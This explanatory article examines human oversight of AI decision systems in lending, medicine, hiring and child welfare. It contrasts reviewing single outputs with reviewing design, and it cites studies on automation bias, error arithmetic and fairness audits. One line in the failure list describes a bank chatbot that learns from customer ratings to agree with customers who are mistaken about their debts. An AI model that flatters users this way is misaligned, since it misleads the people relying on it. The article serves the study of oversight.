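# What overseeing AI outputs catches and what overseeing system design catches

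## Checking single decisions and checking the system behind them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and courts to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Laws increasingly require oversight of such systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, law enforcement and health care. *Human oversight of AI*, published in the psychology magazine In-Mind, explains that overseers under Article 14 must detect both errors and discriminatory outcomes. A person can often find an error by reading one file, but discrimination is harder to detect because it usually shows only when someone compares many files.

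A bank's software scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone below 60. A self-employed plumber scores 52. A loan officer opens the file, sees that the software counted wages but not business income, and grants the loan. This is output oversight, which means judging an AI system's decisions or answers one at a time, before or after they take effect. A colleague in the risk department might instead ask why the cut-off is 60, or whether the old loans that the bank used to build the score included any to self-employed people. This is design oversight, which means judging the choices that all of a system's decisions share (its goal, data, training, rules, thresholds and conditions of use), including by tests and statistics over many outputs. The officer's correction helps only the plumber, while a new cut-off affects everyone who applies from then on, even if it is a mistake.

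Many writers use "human oversight" to mean only the checking of single decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, defines it as "human judgment at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision", such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant. Green distinguishes this from institutional ways of governing an algorithm, such as public task forces. Output oversight is slightly broader than Green's definition because it also includes a reviewer reopening a decision later, for instance on appeal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also concentrates on the moment of decision in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person can still step in then, before the output takes effect.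 The EDPS adds that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into three layers and illustrate them with hospital examples. Real-time oversight means watching outputs as they come and halting, changing or overriding individual ones before they do harm. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight means watching the system over many tasks and then recalibrating, redesigning or retraining it, as a developer does after noticing a model's performance drift. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, such as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. Real-time oversight is output oversight, while systemic oversight is design oversight, as is most compliance work, since an order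 to retrain changes every later output. These are roles, not job titles, so a radiologist may override a false alarm on one scan and also tell the developers that such alarms keep happening.

Suppose an analyst at the bank uses last year's decisions to work out how often the software wrongly refused women and how often it wrongly refused men. This is design oversight, even though the data are outputs, because the analyst is judging the system. Gaube and colleagues similarly place the monitoring of group fairness under longer-term oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks. The number of decisions reviewed and the timing of the review don't determine which kind of oversight it is. An officer who rereads 500 refusals and corrects them one by one is doing output oversight, as is an appeal panel that overturns a refusal six months later, because both are judging individual decisions.

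Some tools involve both kinds of checking. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a fairness monitor that alerts users to possible problems with a system's outputs so that they know which ones to check. A user who examines a flagged decision is overseeing an output. But someone had to decide beforehand what the monitor should treat as unfair, and that choice determines which outputs it flags. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the same point more generally in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, where they say that a person needs a chosen standard of fairness to detect unfair outputs.

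### Eight kinds of failure

A lender's system can go wrong in at least eight ways.

1. A one-off error: the software misreads a smudged payslip and refuses one applicant, with no pattern behind the mistake.
2. A relevant fact missing from the inputs: an applicant has just inherited a house, and the form has no field for it.
3. A fault in data or code: a programming slip makes the software treat yearly income as monthly income for every customer of one branch.
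4. A wrong rule: the bank instructs the software to refuse anyone who has moved house twice in a year, with no lawful or sensible ground for doing so.
5. A wrong target: the bank wants to know who can afford a loan but trains the software on a proxy target, a measurable stand-in such as how much interest past customers paid.
6. Error rates that differ between groups: the software wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants twice as often in one ethnic group as in another.
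7. A tendency learned in training: the bank's chatbot, trained on customers' ratings of its answers, comes to agree with customers who are mistaken about their debts.
8. A change in conditions after launch: interest rates double, and a score built on years of cheap credit no longer predicts who will repay.

Most of these failures look alike to the applicant. The letter of refusal is the same whether the software misread a payslip or the bank chose a bad rule, and the loan officer may see little more than a low score. The kinds of failure also overlap. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The car's training data underrepresented such situations, so the crash reflects a gap in the data more than a change in conditions since launch.

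Finding a fault in the design doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades according to each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. People who oversee a design need the authority to change it, just as a loan officer needs the authority to grant a loan that the software refused.

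### When review adds more errors than it removes

Having a person review every decision can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 yes-or-no loan decisions and gets 3% of them wrong. A loan officer reviews them all and overrides the software, reversing its decision, in 60% of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones. The officer corrects 180 of the 300 errors, leaving 120, but also reverses 485 of the 9,700 correct decisions. The total number of errors therefore rises from 300 to 605.

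The general rule takes three numbers. Let $e$ be the share of decisions that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and $f$ the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses. After review the share of wrong decisions is

$$e(1-s) + (1-e)f.$$

Review lowers the number of errors only if $es > (1-e)f$, or equivalently $e > f/(s+f)$. For this officer, the break-even error rate is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. If the software is wrong less often than that, the officer introduces more errors than they correct. The table shows the results at different error rates for this officer and for one who also catches 60% of the wrong decisions but reverses only 1% of the right ones.

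| Errors in 10,000 decisions before review | Errors after review, if the officer reverses 60% of wrong and 5% of right decisions | Errors after review, if the officer reverses 60% of wrong and 1% of right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 535 | 139 |
| 300 | 605 | 217 |
| 1,000 | 850 | 490 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 880 |

When the system is accurate, the number of errors left after review depends almost entirely on $f$. An officer who caught all 300 errors but reversed 5% of the right decisions would leave the bank with 485 errors.

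If the officer becomes more cautious about overriding, $s$ falls along with $f$. Langer and colleagues analyse how people spot errors using signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error, given the evidence). Caution changes only the response bias. In the simplest version of the theory, where the evidence for wrong and right decisions follows two bell curves of equal width, an officer of unchanged sensitivity who reverses just 1% of right decisions will reverse only about 33% of wrong ones. The bank then has 297 errors, almost as many as it started with. At a 3% error rate, the best this officer can do is about 270 errors, which requires overriding about 83 decisions in all, compared with 665 before. Reducing errors further takes better judgment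 or better information.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compared bail judges in one US city with the algorithm that advised them. When they overrode its recommendations, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. According to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. On average, the misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

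In a survey, the better judges put weight on facts that the algorithm did not consider (the second kind of failure), such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges reacted to things that had nothing to do with the case. After hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they released fewer of the next defendants they saw. So output oversight can help, but a court that lets every judge override the algorithm gets mostly overrides like those of the weaker judges.

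The same arithmetic explains why a competent professional can make a good system worse. In-Mind's article gives the hypothetical example of a hospital tool that gets 90% of diagnoses right, checked by doctors who get 80% right. Suppose that each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question, that the doctors' mistakes are independent of the tool's, and that the doctors always go with their own view. Among 1,000 patients, they fix 80 of the tool's 100 errors but overturn 180 of its 900 correct diagnoses, so the total number of errors doubles to 200. A sensible doctor would defer to the tool some of the time, but it is hard to know when.

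Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 studies and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened results when the AI was better. The same researchers' later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Results vary greatly between studies, and many of the tasks involve working with an AI rather than checking it, so neither average predicts results at a particular bank.

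A second In-Mind article, *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, suggests that people override a system that is usually right because those who carry the responsibility want to contribute something, and because they underrate the system even after seeing its accuracy figures. Both raise $f$. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or the absence of a warning with too little checking, lowers $s$ instead.

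Counting errors also leaves out their cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for this. If an output is correct with probability $q$, an error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and a share $r_H$ of outputs is still wrong after review, then review lowers the expected loss only when

$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Put in the figures for the more discerning loan officer, who brings errors down from 300 to 217. Here $q$ is 0.97 and $r_H$ is 0.0217, so review pays as long as it costs less than 0.83% of the loss from an error. If a wrong loan decision costs €1,000, the bank can afford to spend up to €8.30 on each file. For the officer who leaves 605 errors, no price is low enough. (An applicant may also value having a person to argue with, which the formula does not count.)

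*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates a related limit for people who check AI drafts. If a hidden error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to put right if missed, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. The model assumes that checking never spoils a good draft, so it favors review more than the loan example does. Unlike the fixed 60%, it also accounts for how a checker's effort depends on what the checker believes. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short company briefs. When told that errors were one-tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment had no human subjects, so its results are only suggestive about loan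 officers.

To find out whether its reviewers help, a bank has to estimate $e$, $s$ and $f$. These are rates, so the bank cannot estimate them from a single file.

### How many files it takes to measure a rate

Suppose the bank also runs software that flags applications as possible fraud, and it wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants in one group and 4% in another. These percentages are called false positive rates. An honest applicant in the second group is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. A reviewer may clear every wrongly flagged applicant and still not know that the rates differ.

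Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the formula for how many cases an auditor needs. For two groups of equal size with false positive rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, counting only people who should not be flagged, the number per group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

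The two $z$ values depend on how sure the auditor wants to be. A common choice is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The $z$ values are then 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058 and the squared gap is 0.0004, so the auditor needs roughly 1,140 honest applicants per group. With samples of that size, the auditor would expect about 23 false flags in the 2% group and 46 in the 4% group.

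An auditor needs many more cases when the gap between the groups' false positive rates is small. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,820 cases per group, while telling 2% from 8% takes about 200. The auditor also has to collect more files than the formula gives, because a false positive rate counts only honest applicants. If a tenth of applicants are fraudsters, finding 1,140 honest ones takes about 1,270 files per group.

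Each of those cases also needs a reliable record of the correct decision. An investigation may supply one for fraud flags, but the bank often cannot get one for refused loans, since it never learns whether a person it turned away would have repaid. Angelova and colleagues faced the same problem with bail and had to develop new statistical tools for it. Singh and colleagues caution that the auditor's idea of a correct decision may differ from the one the developers used, in which case the unfairness the audit measures may not be the system's actual unfairness.

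Searching for a gap without knowing which groups to compare is harder still. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a method that looks for patterns in language models' errors and then confirms them on held-back data. In simulations with the small samples that such audits use, the method rarely confirmed even one real pattern when two groups' error rates differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. Finding no pattern in an audit of that size is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

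A single file reveals little about a group's error rate. Suppose an auditor knows that a group's false positive rate is either 2% or 4% and checks one file to find out which. If the software didn't flag an honest applicant, the odds barely shift, because the chance of that result is 98% under the lower rate and 96% under the higher one. A false flag doubles the odds in favour of 4%, but false flags are rare, and an auditor who starts from a complaint has picked the file because it went wrong. Even 100 honest applicants per group would be too few to reliably tell a group with a 2% rate from one with a 4% rate, since the group with the lower rate would show at least as many false flags as the other about one time in four.

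One clean file gives little reassurance either. Lijo gives the standard bound. If an auditor checks $k$ randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, they can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. This bound is 95% for one file, 26% for 10, and about 3% for 100. To get it below 0.85%, the auditor needs to check 352 files and find no errors.

A loan officer who sees 20 honest applicants a day, ten from each group, needs 114 working days to see 1,140 from each. In that time the officer would clear about 69 false flags, one every day or two, and each correction could be sound. But the officer would have to keep a tally to notice that two thirds of the flags fell on one group, and keeping that tally is the start of overseeing the design.

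## Doctors, recruiters and lenders who check AI advice

The loan officer who caught 60% of the software's mistakes was hypothetical, and studies have found that many real doctors, recruiters and bankers catch a far smaller share. Automation bias is part of the reason, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when software marks a harmless shadow on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and the radiologist calls a healthy woman back for tests. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning, as when it marks nothing and the radiologist misses a tumour.

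According to Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision software. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They argued that the bias comes from how people allocate their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). For example, a pilot with many instruments to watch has little attention to spare for one that is nearly always right. But the bias doesn't require a heavy workload. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites studies in which people with only one task also showed it, and more so when the advice was harder to check.

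If attention is the cause, people should check least carefully when errors are rare. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment did this when told that errors were uncommon. For human reviewers, screening mammography is an extreme case of rare errors. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year and detects five or six cancers per 1,000 finds 25 to 30 cancers a year. If software failed to mark a tenth of those, the radiologist would encounter about three such misses a year, and would learn of an overlooked one only if the cancer surfaced later.

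Rare errors are also hard to study. If 1% of suggestions were wrong, 27 radiologists reading 40 mammograms each would see about 11 wrong suggestions in total. Experimenters therefore add wrong suggestions on purpose.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In the best-known of these experiments, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers supplied but attributed to a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

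Experience helped, but even the veterans misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Sánchez cautions against treating these figures as rates for ordinary practice, because real products err far less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment also compares good advice with bad, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below what they managed without AI.

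Wrong advice may mislead doctors whether or not they think an AI wrote it. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

In Sánchez's review, the clearest evidence on errors of omission comes from a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong.

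Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers compared its alerts with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor can dismiss a false alert, which is output oversight, but the missed patients generated no alert to review. Counting them required a statistical study of the whole system.

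Language models give doctors an argument in fluent prose, which is more persuasive than a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, and the other group averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed advice also got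 the first-choice diagnosis right less often, by 18.3 percentage points.

Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the average loss probably understates the loss on those three. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that loss comes from the absence of good advice.

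Time pressure seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to agree with the AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The harmful switches made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but under pressure the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The 7% isn't comparable with Dratsch's figures because it counts all assessments, including the many where the AI was right.

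Regular use of AI may also erode the skill needed to check its advice. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Sánchez treats this only as an early warning, because a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

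Doctors do not copy AI advice in every setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked doctors' clinical notes for traces of the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at identifying which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but there could still be a few harmful cases even if the notes look normal on average.

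### A screening programme built around AI

Experiments with planted errors show what wrong advice does to a doctor. They don't show how patients fare when a clinic organises its work around software that is usually right. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested exactly that, with about 106,000 women. In the ordinary Swedish programme two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI group's routine differed:

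1. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total.
3. For scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists read the images without the marks first and then with them, although they could see the risk score from the start.
4. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

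Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These include tumours that both the radiologist and the software missed, so the rate is a good test for errors of omission. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, with 44% less reading work.

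Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced these results under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. The heading is stronger than the data support. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they succeeded. They didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

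The results of MASAI and the experiments with planted errors are compatible. In earlier studies the same software gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that screening finds, so its advice was wrong far less often than the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment. A radiologist can lose a little accuracy on the cases where the software errs and still gain overall. Some of that loss may well have occurred in MASAI, most plausibly among cancers with lower scores, which a single radiologist read while seeing a reassuring score.

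The MASAI trial evaluated the whole routine, including who reads which images, how many people read them and when the marks appear. It is therefore design oversight of a system that includes output oversight, and a favourable result doesn't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. The trial also had no group without radiologists. ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, comes closer to isolating what people add. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI could replace one of two radiologists in that study without lowering the number of cancers found, and AI alone also found about as many as two radiologists did.

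In November 2026 England launched a larger trial, a three-year programme to test AI tools in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Recruiters and lenders with a fair and a biased AI

Discrimination in hiring or lending may never be visible in a single file, unlike a missed tumour, which eventually becomes apparent in the patient. To test whether human reviewers prevent such discrimination, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues varied the AI's design and let the professionals override it (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

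The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, as a stand-in for doing a job. Each also played a trust game, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and could return any amount, including nothing. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The researchers had tried a standard bias-reduction toolkit but could not get it to protect both characteristics at once. Dropping the two inputs lowered accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%, measured by cross-validation on the same 528 people.

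Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. One group decided alone, another saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and lenders earned more if their borrower had returned more money. The researchers told the third group that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

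| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender | Favoured women | No gap | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Favoured Germans | Favoured Germans |

Professionals followed the two AIs about equally. The generic AI gave men much better grades than women, and it turned the reviewers' preference for women into a preference for men. The reviewers knew about the bias and could override the AI, but this did not protect women. Changing the design closed the gender gap. The preference for Germans remained because reviewers could still see each applicant's nationality and factor it into their own judgement, even though the model no longer used it.

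Gaudeul and colleagues diagnose algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice, rather than automation bias, because the professionals followed the advice so little. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The professionals who had AI advice earned no more than those who had none, though most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time.

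Weak reliance on AI advice can still change the outcome for a group. Suppose recruiters choose the woman in 52% of mixed pairs, and an AI that always grades the man higher changes their minds in 5 pairs out of 100. Women are now chosen in 47% of pairs, so men have the advantage, even though no single recruiter appears to defer to the AI and most have overridden it many times.

The researchers also note that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with their own preferences. This is weaker evidence of aversion, because a recruiter who ignored the AI completely would also agree with it more often when their tastes were similar. In the experiment, people's stated preferences affected their choices to the same degree whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. This eases the worry that biased reviewers would use a fair AI's grades to discriminate more precisely.

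The experiment was a paid game, which limits what it can show. The stakes were around five euros, "job performance" meant adding numbers, and the professionals knew only six facts about each applicant. They got no feedback on whether the AI was any good, and some of the 13 interviewed afterward doubted that software could grade an interview at all. Because they followed the AI's advice so little, the experiment is weak evidence about offices where staff approve nearly everything the software recommends. Both the harm from the biased design and the benefit from the fair one would probably be larger there.

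A study of real recruiting was more favourable to human review. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has software that recommends candidates for each vacancy, and its recruiters can use the recommendations or skip them and search the CV database themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared how often qualified men and women reached each list of candidates across 58,765 vacancies. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the software's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who reviewed the recommendations, then searched for more candidates.

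Two differences between Jobindex and the Commission's experiment could explain this. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they cannot easily act on a preference for men or women. Recruiters can also add people the software overlooked, whereas the professionals in the experiment could only pick one of two people. But the Jobindex comparison isn't randomised. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the vacancies with and without recommendations may have differed from the start.

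### When people and AI together beat either alone

Newer medical studies fit the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which combining people and AI helped when the people were the better judges. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by the trade magazine Medical Economics, found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that doctors improved with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but did not reliably beat the AI alone.

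In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, an assistant built on a language model, and could change their responses. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors were still less accurate with CORA's help than CORA was alone.

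In 171 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, and the doctors switched to the correct answer in 110 of them. In 48 cases the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, and the doctors kept their answer in 31. Even if they had kept it in all 48, they would still have answered fewer cases correctly than CORA, because they rejected its correct advice in 61.

The break-even formula for human review leads to the same conclusion. Viewed as reviewers of CORA's answers, the doctors corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers, so $s$ is about 34%, and ended up wrong on 67 of its 644 right ones, so $f$ is about 10%. Review of that quality reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time, so review increased the number of errors from 92 to 128.

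People have the best chance of improving on the AI when they have information it lacks, as the best bail judges did. Sánchez suggests that their chances also depend on how easily they can check the advice. In colonoscopy, software points out a spot for the doctor to examine. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, using the software raised the share found to have adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a diagnosis written by a language model takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who could not solve the case alone may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly.

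### Training, explanations and judging first

Training is the most obvious remedy, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial were still misled after 20 hours of it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may have reduced the effect without removing it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they are trained to use it.

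Explanations have done poorly at helping doctors catch bad AI advice. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of each recommendation did not solve the problem. In another study, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation helps a reviewer only if it looks worse when the advice is wrong, but a fluent model can produce a plausible argument for wrong advice too.

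Having a real source to check did not reliably help doctors spot a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors in their study to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors accepted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they saw support and in 23 of 25 if they saw none. Citations therefore helped doctors take good advice but also made bad advice harder to resist. The groups in the second comparison are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

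Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's advice has better support. Researchers quoted in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, found that doctors deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion first, especially if it came with an explanation. But the pathologists and the doctors who used CORA had all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and some still gave up correct ones. Judging first also leaves a record of the reviewer's initial answer, which lets an organisation count helpful and harmful changes of mind.

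A stricter version hides the AI's result from the reviewer altogether. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read the images without seeing the software's findings. If the software's risk score passed a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. The software could not influence the first readings, but radiologists considered its warnings at the meeting, where they could still give them too much or too little weight.

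The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of outcomes, though the experiment tested none of them. Researchers can easily give feedback in an experiment where they know the right answers, but an employer or a welfare office has to record each override and then find out, sometimes years later, whether it was right.

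## Staff who could overrule a child-welfare score and a health-needs score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving staff on its child-protection hotline a computed risk score for reports of possible neglect. A software fault made some of the scores wrong, but staff could overrule any score. Their decisions show how people respond to wrong advice when the outcome affects a real family.

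### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports a concern about a child to the hotline, a call worker recommends whether to send someone to investigate the family ("screen in" the report) or not ("screen out"). A supervisor makes the final decision. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of physical or sexual abuse, so staff have a choice only in other cases, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

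The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates its score from county records on everyone named in a report, including records of earlier child-welfare cases, jail, probation and mental-health treatment. The first version combined two models (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). One estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again if the county screened out the first report. Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest of these scores. If an older child scored 12 and 15 and a younger one 7 and 11, the screen showed 15.

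A report that scored 18 or more on the removal model was labelled a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still screen it out. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) describes the label as a default.

The tool fetched its inputs from county databases as each report came in, and some queries wrongly returned zero. A family with six earlier reports might be scored as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high.

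### How call workers treated the wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each report should have received and compared it with the score on the worker's screen. Their data ran to December 2017 and covered 11,802 reports. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores about real children would be unethical, so the researchers used the fault as a natural experiment, a comparison created by accident.

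Workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports that should have been labeled mandatory, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

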